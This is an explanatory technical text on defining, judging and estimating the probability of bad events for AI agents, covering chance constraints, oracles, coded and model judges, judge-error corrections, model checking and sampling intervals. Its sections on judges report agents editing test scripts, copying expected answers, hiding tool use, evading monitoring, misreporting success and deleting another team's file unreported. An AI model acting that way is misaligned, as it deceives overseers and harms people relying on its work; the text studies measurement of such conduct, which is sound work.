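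Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can rank all policies in the same way as a rule combining several rewards only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. "Maximise one reward, provided that another reaches a threshold" is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. A cost budget has this form, and so does a chance constraint once a reward on the enlarged state represents the event probability. The proof uses a discount factor below one, but the three agents above show the same failure without discounting.

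How much this matters depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order, because training rarely finds the best one. A weaker requirement is that the reward make one chosen policy optimal. Some Markov reward does this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, but designers would generally need to know the right policy already to write that reward.

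Some instructions can't be expressed as events either. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state", which concerns what the agent could have done, while B depends only on what happened. In a known environment, designers could list the states from which the agent can't return to the start and define the bad event as entering any of them, but the list might be wrong in other environments.

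### Learning under a chance constraint

Cost budgets remain popular partly because a total cost is a sum over steps, which suits standard reinforcement learning methods, while a yes-or-no event can depend on the whole run. Chen and Paternain report that direct estimates of how a policy change affects the event probability are unbiased but very noisy in long runs. They compromise by counting windows of consecutive steps, treating a window as safe only if all its steps are safe. Windows of one step give a cost budget, and a window as long as the run gives the chance constraint. In their simulated driving and rolling tasks, this approach traded return against safety better than either extreme.

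In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) showed that chance constraints need not require much more data. The bad event is a run whose discounted total cost exceeds a budget d, and its probability may not exceed δ. They add the remaining budget to the state and round it so that every violation is still counted. The violation probability then follows a step-by-step recursion. For each state and action, the learner samples next states, forms a set of plausible transition probabilities and uses the worst of them in the recursion. The same sets work for every policy, so the learner doesn't need new data to test each one.

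Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples their method needs is

|S| × |A| × [1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²)].

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, ε is the acceptable shortfall in return, and ρ is a safety margin (not Geibel and Wysotzki's risk). With high probability, the method returns a policy that meets the chance constraint and earns within ε of the best policy whose violation probability is at least ρ below the limit, apart from any error by the planner. The first term is the usual requirement for learning a good policy without any constraint. The second term is the amount needed to certify safety, and it quadruples when ρ is halved.

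Lu and Yi also proved a lower bound of the same form, showing that any learner that succeeds on every such problem with probability at least two-thirds needs at least roughly as many samples. The bounds are on the amount of data, not computing time. The method assumes that the learner can sample from any state and action, that each state-action pair has only a few possible next states, and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may be very hard. The guarantee also covers only deterministic policies.

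One test of the method used a simulated power grid with a battery. The bad event was too much total overload on the lines, and its probability could be at most 15 percent. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the method found the best allowed policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. A method using a cost budget strict enough to guarantee the same limit could reach at most 4.455, even with perfect knowledge of the grid. The chance constraint was less restrictive, as the theory predicts, but it improved the return by only about 0.2 percent.

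### Testing the advantages of events

One argument for defining bad events is that the definition is separate from the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant whose return is its yield. It seems wrong to them to make the return also account for an explosion that could kill people. Separation also lets designers change the reward without redefining failure. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, labelled events such as collisions and road departures in a simulated driving agent's training log, regardless of the reward. They then recomputed what the agent would have learned in the final stage of training without the penalties for those events. The original agent had reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, but the new one reached it from none and left the road every time. The same definition of failure applied to both agents, but labelling the events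 did not teach the agent to avoid them. Once designers train on B, through a penalty or an adjustable coefficient, the event becomes part of what the agent optimises.

A probability is also easier to interpret, because someone who has never seen the reward function can understand "one run in 572" but not a penalty of 1,000. Ganai and colleagues complain that the threshold in a cost budget often needs a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. However, a cost that simply counts violations is also easy to interpret, and a probability can be hard to interpret when the event depends on an obscure threshold. In the power-grid test, "at most 15 percent of runs" is clear, but the event is a discounted overload score above 0.3. A clear unit also doesn't determine what the limit should be. The car company's limit of one crash in 100 million miles came from weighing the harm of an accident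 against the benefit of driving, which still requires an exchange rate between the two.

Event probabilities are easier to compare across agents than returns are. Two agents trained on different rewards have returns on different scales, but designers can apply the same B to both. The comparison is fair only if the starting conditions, environment, run length and judge are also the same. Even then, the agent with the lower probability may be less useful. Peng and colleagues' robot arms, for example, avoided violations by touching nothing.

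Finally, designers need to describe only the bad outcomes. They do not have to choose a numerical penalty for every scuffed wall or dropped fork, a difficulty that Abel and colleagues mention in connection with rewards. They still have to decide which scuffs count as bad, or provide labelled trajectories from which a program can learn the boundary. Anything they leave out counts as acceptable. For example, B is 0 if the server agent makes a backup, deletes the original and then publishes the backup online. The task still needs a reward, but that reward no longer has to include a penalty for disaster.

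## Deciding whether the event occurred: code, people and models as judges

The definition of a bad event assumes that B has a value on every run, but code, a person or a model has to determine that value. A three-state monitor can do this for the server agent, though many events that designers care about are harder to recognise.

### An oracle for catastrophes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the judge an explicit part of the problem in *learning with catastrophes*, which he first posted in 2016. In his model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a reward and a transcript of the agent's observations and actions. During training, the designers can consult an oracle, perhaps a quality-assurance analyst, that marks any transcript as catastrophic or not. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has done anything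 in the real world. Once deployed, the agent cannot consult the oracle, because nobody has time to review each proposed action. A single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

Christiano wants the oracle to mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible and ones people could reasonably expect it to handle. Without the second condition, an invented run in which every instrument gives false readings could count against the agent.

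The first condition makes the event depend on how good the agent's choice was, as well as on what happened. Suppose again that one in ten of the server agent's backups fails silently. Two judges can then correctly report different rates because they are judging different events. One asks only whether the agent deleted data that had no working copy, and finds the bad event in 0.00185 of runs. The other excuses the agent for trusting a backup that seemed to work, and finds it in 0.00175.

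Christiano also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. In the comments on *learning with catastrophes*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, called this assumption somewhat strong. If the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything computable, some environment will produce a catastrophe regardless of the agent's actions, so no policy is safe. Designers must therefore either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the actions too, probably by whether they would knowably cause harm. Shah noted that an oracle that judges actions this way covers only catastrophes the agent could have foreseen. A commenter called rmoehn replied that Christiano's two conditions already cover the agent's decisions, and that an agent required to prevent every catastrophe would neglect its main task. Shah and rmoehn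 agreed that the oracle has to decide when the agent is accountable, and that Christiano should have stated this requirement.

Christiano thinks a person can be the oracle for weak systems. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human reader, so he proposes a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent in training. The team would also need a solution to what he calls the informed oversight problem, roughly how a judge can learn enough about an agent's action to evaluate it. Much of the difficulty then lies in building the team. Another commenter, avturchin, suggested training a separate model to predict the oracle's verdicts, for use when there is no time to consult the oracle.

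### Coded rules

Code returns the same result every time it runs on the same record. In *C3*, Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote a coded judge for a language-model agent that answers questions by searching a collection of texts. At each turn the agent must either search or give its final answer. The code detects two kinds of bad event. One is an invalid action, such as a search command with no closing tag, a call to a tool that does not exist, or any action after the final answer. The other is a query loop, in which the agent repeats an earlier search from the same run.

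Before comparing two queries, the program removes differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. An exact match counts as a loop. To find near matches, the program breaks each query into overlapping groups of three characters, called trigrams, and divides the number of trigrams that the queries share by the number that occur in either. A result of at least 0.9 also counts as a loop if the query has at least eight characters.

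This rule only approximates what the designers care about. If the agent searches for "who wrote Hamlet" and then "author of Hamlet", it has asked the same question twice, but the code finds no loop. "Population of Springfield in 2018" and "population of Springfield in 2019" share 30 of their 32 distinct trigrams, a score of 0.94, so a sensible follow-up question counts as a loop. Jian and colleagues also chose to exclude some failures from the event, including runs that end without an answer and formatting errors that affect only the strictest scoring.

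Agents trained in different ways ran on the same 51,713 questions. Query loops occurred in 0.474 percent of runs for one agent, 0.159 percent for another and 0.064 percent (about 33 runs) for a third.

Code can be a poor judge if the agent can interfere with it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a programming benchmark where the agent can view and edit every file in its folder, including the script that tests its solution. The agent can cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the script so that every test passes. To catch this, *EvilGenie* keeps a random 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, outside the folder without telling the agent. It also checks whether the agent has edited the test files.

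*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in command-line tasks, designed so that code can detect when an agent exploits one. Efroni's reason is that human and model judges can both be unreliable. The code counts exploits of the planted loopholes reliably, but it would miss a trick nobody anticipated.

### People who label whole runs

People can often recognise a bad run without being able to write the rule for it. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be acceptable at low speed to avoid an obstacle but not at high speed on a clear road. The method needs only a yes-or-no label for a whole run or for its beginning. Such labels do not identify the step at fault. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the first violation happened somewhere in steps 21 to 40.

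TraCeS trains a neural network to narrow this down. The method assumes that nothing later can undo a violation, so the probability that a run is still free of violations can only stay the same or fall. The network reads the run one step at a time and keeps a summary of what has happened, much as a monitor keeps its state. For each step it produces a factor f between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is its estimate that the run is still acceptable:

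P(no violation by step t) = f₀ × f₁ × … × fₜ

Each factor is therefore the new estimate divided by the previous one. Training adjusts the network until the products of these factors fit the labels. For the server agent's run "wait, wait, delete", a trained network might give factors of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05, with a product of 0.049. The small third factor points to the deletion. After a backup, the same deletion should get a factor close to 1, because the network's summary includes the backup.

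The factors measure evidence of a violation but do not prove that a step caused it. A step in a rejected run gets a factor near 1 if similar steps are also common in accepted runs. Low and colleagues describe the factors as a substitute signal useful for control and do not claim to recover the true cost of each step. The network also estimates how uncertain each factor is, which helps choose the runs most worth labelling. The agent then trains against the factors, with a target that at least 90 percent of its runs be acceptable, which is a chance constraint with an event probability of at most 0.1.

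On 12 simulated control tasks, TraCeS found policies that met a safety limit without access to the limit or the cost of each step. It needed far fewer labels than a baseline with equally little information, and was competitive with methods that had more. It also tolerated a fair amount of error in the labels. In the main tests, however, the labels came from a hidden cost in the simulator, and people labelled runs only in a small additional study. The results are therefore better evidence that a network can learn from labels on whole runs than that people can label runs well. Rare events would also be harder to learn, because a thousand random runs of the server agent would include only about two bad ones.

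### Language models that read transcripts

A language model can read far more transcripts than people can. Gabor and colleagues compared a model judge, the held-out tests and the check for edited files with human review. They found that the model was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases and that the held-out tests added very little.

A case can be ambiguous because the event is poorly defined. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play chess in a test of "your ability". In all 20 runs, the model used a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves, and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition of the model's own ability as what it can do through its own knowledge and reasoning, the model did not use the engine in any of five runs. It may have read the original wording as allowing any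 available tool, or the definition may have made it more careful about a rule it already understood. A more accurate judge could not decide whether the first 20 runs were cheating, because "your ability" did not specify whether the model was allowed to use an engine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model judge on a larger scale in July 2026. In the hacking tasks of AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an agent must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. It cheats if it leaves the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. The judge reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and labels both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand. Such cases may be easier to spot than the rest,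 so this test could make the judge look more sensitive than it is. AISI presents its cheating rates as lower bounds because the judge may miss some cases.

AISI also asked the agents about their own conduct. The agents did not reliably admit to cheating, and less than half the time they described it as wrong. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating either, so a judge needs to see the actions.

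Human review can remove false alarms from a model judge's results, but it cannot recover cases the judge never flagged. When NIST, the US standards agency, analyzed its own past evaluations, it had people check every case of successful cheating that it reported. NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool rather than as absolute claims about any model.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

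Two numbers describe how often a judge errs. Its sensitivity is the share of bad runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good runs that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true event probability, the judge flags a share p × sensitivity of all runs correctly and a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) wrongly. Together these make up the observed rate:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

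Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

and solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity reads a million runs of the original server agent, whose event probability is 0.00175. On average, the results are as follows.

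| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 1,573 | 175 | 1,748 |
| Good runs | 9,983 | 988,269 | 998,252 |
| Total | 11,556 | 988,444 | 1,000,000 |

The observed rate is about 1.2 percent, more than six times the true probability, and 86 percent of the flags are false. The judge wrongly flags only one good run in a hundred, but good runs outnumber bad ones by 571 to 1. For half of the flags to be correct, the judge's specificity would have to be 99.84 percent.

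The formula recovers the true probability, since (0.011556 − 0.01) / 0.89 is 0.00175. But when events are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate greatly. If the specificity is 98.9 percent and the designers assume 99, they will calculate a probability of 0.0029, which is 64 percent too high. If it is 99.2 percent, they will get a negative probability. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. If the judge catches 80 percent of bad runs and the designers assume 90, their estimate will be only 11 percent too low. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within about 0.02 percentage points would take roughly a quarter of a million good runs with known labels.

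False alarms also hide improvements. If the server agent learns to check for a backup and its event probability falls to zero, the observed rate falls only from 1.16 to 1.00 percent. This judge would also turn the highest and lowest query-loop rates that Jian and colleagues found, 0.474 and 0.064 percent, into 1.42 and 1.06 percent, so the highest rate would be about a third above the lowest instead of about seven times as high. Code can measure such rates because, when it correctly implements a precise rule, it raises no false alarms under that rule. For example, a monitor that reads only the server agent's log misses the bad runs in which a backup failed silently, but every run it flags is bad.

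When the event has no such rule, people can review the flagged runs. If they make no mistakes, they will confirm 1,573 of the 11,556 flags in the table, and dividing that number by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct total of 1,748 bad runs. The designers no longer need the specificity, but they still need to know how many bad runs the judge missed. Only about one in 5,600 unflagged runs is bad, so a reviewer who reads a thousand of them will probably find none.

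A second model could review the flags instead. If it were as accurate as the first model and its errors were independent of the first's, only about 7 percent of the runs flagged by both would be false alarms. But the same transcripts may well mislead both language models, which would make the improvement smaller.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on new runs as on the runs used to measure them. A more capable agent could break this assumption by taking harmful actions that look inoffensive, as *Learning with catastrophes* describes. If the judge's sensitivity fell to zero, the observed rate would consist only of false alarms and be about 1 percent, the same as for an agent that never causes a bad event.

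### Reading published event rates

Judge errors matter less when the event is common. *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety assessment report"; 茄子, 2026) gives the highest count from the AISI study: GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 percent. AISI calls its rates lower bounds, which is correct only if false alarms are rarer than missed cases. If the judge had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, the corrected rate would be 14.7 percent, slightly above the published figure. If the specificity were 95 percent instead, the corrected rate would be 10.7 percent, below the published figure.

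When the event is rarer, the same judge errors can change the conclusion. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 percent and of misrepresenting success in about another 2 percent. If a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity had produced either figure, the true rate would be about 1.1 percent and about half of the flags would be false. With 98 percent specificity, every flag could be false.

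The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers both common and rare cheating. Its reward-hacking measure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a run counts as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should not cross. In one run, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. Code could check for the deletion and the missing report, but deciding whether an agent has undermined a goal will often take judgement. The tracker's front page does not identify who or what makes that judgement, or give an error rate for it.

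The share of runs the judge flagged as cheating ranges from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a judge flags bad runs more often than good ones, the share of all runs it flags is at least its false-alarm rate, which is the share of good runs it flags. The judge's false-alarm rate on GPT-6.2 Astra's runs was therefore at most 0.8 percent, ignoring sampling error, but every run it flagged for that model could still be a false alarm.

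If the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, Gray Swan's ranking is still correct on average, because the difference between two observed rates is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The ratios between models are less reliable. Gemini 4 Neon's observed rate of 8.0 percent is ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent, but with a false-alarm rate of 0.7 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent, the true rates would be about 8.2 and 0.11 percent, a ratio of 73. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Faisal gives an interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, whose observed rate was 4.1 percent.

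## What the initial probability is and how to compute it from a known model

Here, the initial probability is the chance of the bad event under the base policy, measured from the start of a run, before the agent has done anything. The base policy is the agent before anyone retrains it or adds a safeguard. For the server agent, the initial probability is 0.00175. "Initial" can also describe a prior belief, meaning someone's estimate before they have seen any data, which is not the sense used here. A manager who has never seen the agent's code might guess 1 percent and then revise the guess after reading some logs, but the agent's event probability would stay the same.

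### Working backwards from the end of a run

Designers who know the policy and the transition probabilities can compute the initial probability one step at a time, starting from the end of the run. Let Vₖ(x) be the probability of the event from state x with k steps left, where x includes the monitor's state. The agent's next action takes it to some state x′ with k − 1 steps left. By the Markov property, the way it reached x′ makes no difference to what happens afterwards, so the probability from there is Vₖ₋₁(x′). Averaging over everything that could happen next gives

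Vₖ(x) = Σ π(a | x) × P(x′ | x, a) × Vₖ₋₁(x′),

where the sum covers every action a and next state x′. V is 1 once the event has occurred and 0 once it no longer can, which includes any run that reaches its last step safely. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, derive the same recursion for the probability of staying safe, which is 1 − V.

If the server agent has no backup, backing up at the next step contributes 0.5 × 0 to the probability of the bad event, deleting contributes 0.001 × 1, and waiting contributes 0.499 times the probability with one fewer step left.

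| Steps left | Calculation | Event probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 + 0.499 × 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.001 + 0.499 × 0.001 | 0.001499 |
| 3 | 0.001 + 0.499 × 0.001499 | 0.001748 |

The last line matches the total from listing the three bad trajectories. For a run of fifty steps, the table would need only fifty lines, and the answer would be 0.001996.

If runs can start in different states, the initial probability is the average of V over the start distribution. If a backup already existed at the start of one run in five, for example, the initial probability would be 0.8 × 0.001748 + 0.2 × 0, or about 0.0014. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding an artificial first state gives the same result, if it leads to the real start states with the same probabilities as the start distribution.

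With no limit on the length of a run, V is the same on both sides of the equation. For the server agent, V = 0.001 + 0.499V, so V is 0.001/0.501, or about 0.001996. Once a backup exists, the monitor never changes state again and the equation becomes V = V, which any number satisfies. The correct probability is the smallest nonnegative solution, which here is 0.

Programs usually find the smallest solution by starting from zero and repeating the recursion. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that stopping early gives only a lower bound, which can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose that at each step, an agent in some state has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the event, the same chance of reaching permanent safety, and otherwise stays in that state. The true probability of the event is one half, but a thousand rounds of the recursion give only about 0.001. Hamel-De le Court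 and colleagues therefore use variants of the method that take longer to stop but also produce an upper bound.

In very long runs, V can be close to 1 from every state, so Jang and colleagues instead measure how fast the chance of staying safe shrinks. Under fairly general conditions, after many steps this chance is multiplied by the same factor γ at each step, whatever the starting state. For the event "the server agent deletes the data, with or without a backup", γ is 0.999. A second quantity, which depends on the state, measures how much safer one starting state is than another.

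### The event probability as a value function

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. V is therefore the value function of a player who receives an undiscounted reward of 1 when the event occurs, as does the adversary that Uesato and colleagues describe. The policy is fixed, so the player cannot control the agent.

This allows V to be learned from experience when the transition probabilities are unknown. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), a program estimates the probability of staying safe and updates it after each observed transition, using the estimate for the state the agent has just reached. The method needs examples of safety as well as failure. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a test on a simulated hopping robot in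 which falls were the only signal, and the trained network classified every state as unsafe. This may be because a probability of 1 everywhere satisfies all the equations in the recursion if no state has its event probability fixed at 0.

During a run, V also gives the probability of the event given what has happened so far. For the server agent, it starts at 0.001748. After the first step it is 0 if the agent backed up, 1 if it deleted the data and 0.001499 if it waited. The average of these, weighted by the probabilities of the three actions, is again 0.001748. V is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. By the end of the run it is 0 or 1, and the probability that it ends at 1 is the initial probability.

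Therefore, if the event is rare, V is rarely high. The chance that V ever reaches a level c is at most the initial probability divided by c, so the server agent's V reaches one half in at most 0.35 percent of runs. At least half of those runs end in the event.

The event can still come without warning. In the run "wait, wait, delete", V falls from 0.001748 to 0.001499 to 0.001, because the agent has fewer steps left in which to delete anything, and then jumps to 1 at the deletion. An alarm based on V can only help when danger builds over several steps, as it often does when a car approaches a junction too fast.

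### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking applies this kind of calculation to any finite model. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field to algorithms from the 1980s for verifying randomised programs. The user specifies the states, the transition probabilities and a query in temporal logic, such as one for the probability of eventually reaching a violation. A program such as PRISM or Storm then builds the model and solves the equations. The answer is exact for the model, apart from numerical error.

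To check a trained agent, the program combines the policy and the environment into a Markov chain, in which each state leads to others with fixed probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) compares this method with two alternatives, both of which would give misleading results for the server agent. The first follows only the most likely action in each state. The server agent's most likely action is always to back up, so the event would appear to have probability zero. The second ignores the policy and finds the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce, which are 0 and 1 for the server.

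In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The model has 717 states and was built from the records of about 17,000 patients. An artificial initial state leads to each other state with a probability equal to the share of patients who arrived at intensive care in that state. Under the trained policy, the probability of death is 0.1249, the lowest any policy can achieve in this model. Under the worst possible policy, it is 0.367.

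These figures are exact for the model but may not be accurate for patients. Each state stands for a cluster of patients whose conditions differ, and the transition probabilities reflect treatment between 2001 and 2012. Gross also found that the policy relied mostly on the previous dose of fluids rather than on the patient's changing condition. The policy is still optimal in the model, but it may work badly outside it.

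The main obstacle to model checking is the number of states, because a checker generally has to hold all of them in memory along with their probabilities (*Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2020). *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (2019) cites a limit of roughly 10⁸ states for PRISM, depending on the model's structure. Highly regular models can be larger. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than 10¹⁰ states.

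Language models are far beyond this range. They generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of length 10. Working backwards does not help much, because a language model's next token can depend on all the text so far. Every different beginning is therefore a separate state, whereas the server agent's many trajectories pass through the same few states.

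One response is to keep only the most likely tokens at each step. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) adds tokens, most likely first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a cap, and merges the rest into a single end state. With a threshold of 80 percent and a cap of 15 tokens, generating five tokens with Mistral-7B still produced about 255,000 states, which took 13 hours to build and check. The computed probability that the text would lean towards men after "The player won because" was 0.0365. This is only a lower bound, because keeping 80 percent at each of five steps guarantees coverage of just 33 percent of the total probability, and the cap can reduce that further.

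*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) used a similar tree to study harmful requests. When four open models always chose their most likely next token, none of them gave a harmful response to any of 100 requests. But the probability of harmful text computed from the tree was 0.211 for one version of Mistral-7B, and between 0.002 and 0.004 for the other three models.

Pruning is less suitable for rare events, because the discarded branches may contain all of them. With a threshold of 99 percent, the server agent's tree would keep only the backup and wait actions, which together have a probability of 0.999. It would discard every deletion, so the computed event probability would be zero.

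### Learning a small model from logs

When no model exists, designers can run the agent many times and count bad runs, or use its logs to learn a small Markov chain and check that. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach to warn of violations while an agent is running. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions. For a household agent that must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. Each combination of answers is a state of the chain.

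The transition probabilities are estimated from the logs. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, so the estimated probability of that transition is 0.168. PRISM then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe when starting from each state, and the software intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

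Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated self-driving car, with 30 recorded runs for each scenario. In all seven scenarios with a collision or traffic violation, the alarm came before the violation. They measured false alarms on a separate set of safe runs.

| Alarm when predicted violation probability exceeds | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe runs |
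|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 30% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is of little use because the same setting also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the only setting with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

The false alarms also cast doubt on the predicted probabilities. If the probabilities were exact, at least half of the alarms at the 50 percent setting would come before a violation. With false alarms on 75 percent of safe runs, that requires at least 43 percent of all runs to contain a violation. Violations may be that common in scenarios designed to provoke them, but in ordinary driving the same chain would greatly overstate the risk.

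In household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6 percent of runs and completed 59.4 percent of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever its predicted probability of staying safe fell below 90 percent reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6 percent, but reduced completion to 10.4 percent. When the agent was instead warned and allowed to reconsider, it behaved unsafely in 14.1 percent of runs and completed 47.7 percent of its tasks. Both interventions change the policy, so the chain learned from the old logs no longer gives the probability of the event for the agent in use.

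Thirty runs are too few for a statistical guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that getting within 0.1 of the true probability with 95 percent confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. The server agent's bad event is so rare that an error of 0.1 would be far too large.

Thirty logs of the server agent would have only a 5 percent chance of including a bad run. If they contained no deletions, plain counting would give the event a probability of zero. For household tasks, Wang and colleagues add one to the count of every possible transition, so that transitions missing from the logs get a nonzero probability. With typical logs, doing the same for the server agent would raise the estimated probability of the event to about 3 percent, 18 times the true figure.

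A poor choice of facts causes errors that more logs would not correct. In the chain, the future depends only on the current combination of answers. If the stove may be left for ten minutes, absences of one minute and nine minutes are the same state, so the predicted risk does not rise as the limit approaches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover such errors. For traffic rules with deadlines, they add a countdown to the chain to track the time left, but this requires many more states.

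## Estimating the probability by running the agent

Designers who have no model of the environment can run the agent n times and divide the number of bad runs by n. This fraction is the Monte Carlo estimate:

p̂ = (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ) / n

Here Bᵢ is the value of B on run i, assuming the judge makes no errors. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true probability p. Each Bᵢ has expected value p, so their sum has expected value np, and dividing by n gives p. This holds for any n, and the runs don't have to be independent as long as each follows the right distribution.

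Independence matters for the size of the error. Because Bᵢ is always 0 or 1, Bᵢ² equals Bᵢ, and the variance of Bᵢ is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up to np(1 − p), so p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

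For the server agent, with p = 0.00175, the formula gives these figures.

| Runs | Expected bad runs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 17 | 24% |
| 57,100 | 100 | 10% |
| 5,710,000 | 9,980 | 1% |

For a rare event, the estimate's relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of bad runs. Reducing it to 10 percent therefore takes about a hundred bad runs, however rare the event is.

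### Intervals for small counts

Testers often report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with p̂ in place of the unknown p. This 95 percent interval relies on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent runs approximately normal. The interval works badly for rare events. With two bad runs in 1,000, it extends from −0.0008 to 0.0048, which includes negative probabilities. With none, it has zero width, which would mean the event is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out both defects in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. For the server agent, intervals computed this way from 1,000 runs would contain the true probability only about 82 percent of the time, mostly because 17 percent of such tests find no bad runs.

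The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. If k of n runs are bad and k is neither 0 nor n, its ends L and U solve two equations:

P(k or more bad runs, if p = L) = 0.025

P(k or fewer bad runs, if p = U) = 0.025

When there are no bad runs (k = 0), the lower limit L is 0. For two bad runs in 1,000, the interval is 0.00024 to 0.0072. Intervals computed this way contain the true probability in at least 95 percent of repeated tests, whatever that probability is.

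Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation than the normal interval, because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. However, their main simulations drew true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, so very few were close to zero. If an agent ten times safer than the server agent were tested with 1,000 runs, the 95 percent Wilson interval would contain the true probability of a bad run in only 84 percent of such tests, because it would miss whenever there was exactly one bad run. The exact interval would contain it in 99 percent, so the extra width is worth having when bad events are rare.

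When there are no bad runs, testers usually want only an upper bound. The chance of n good runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. Keeping 2.5 percent for each end, as the two-sided interval does, would give about 3.7/n.

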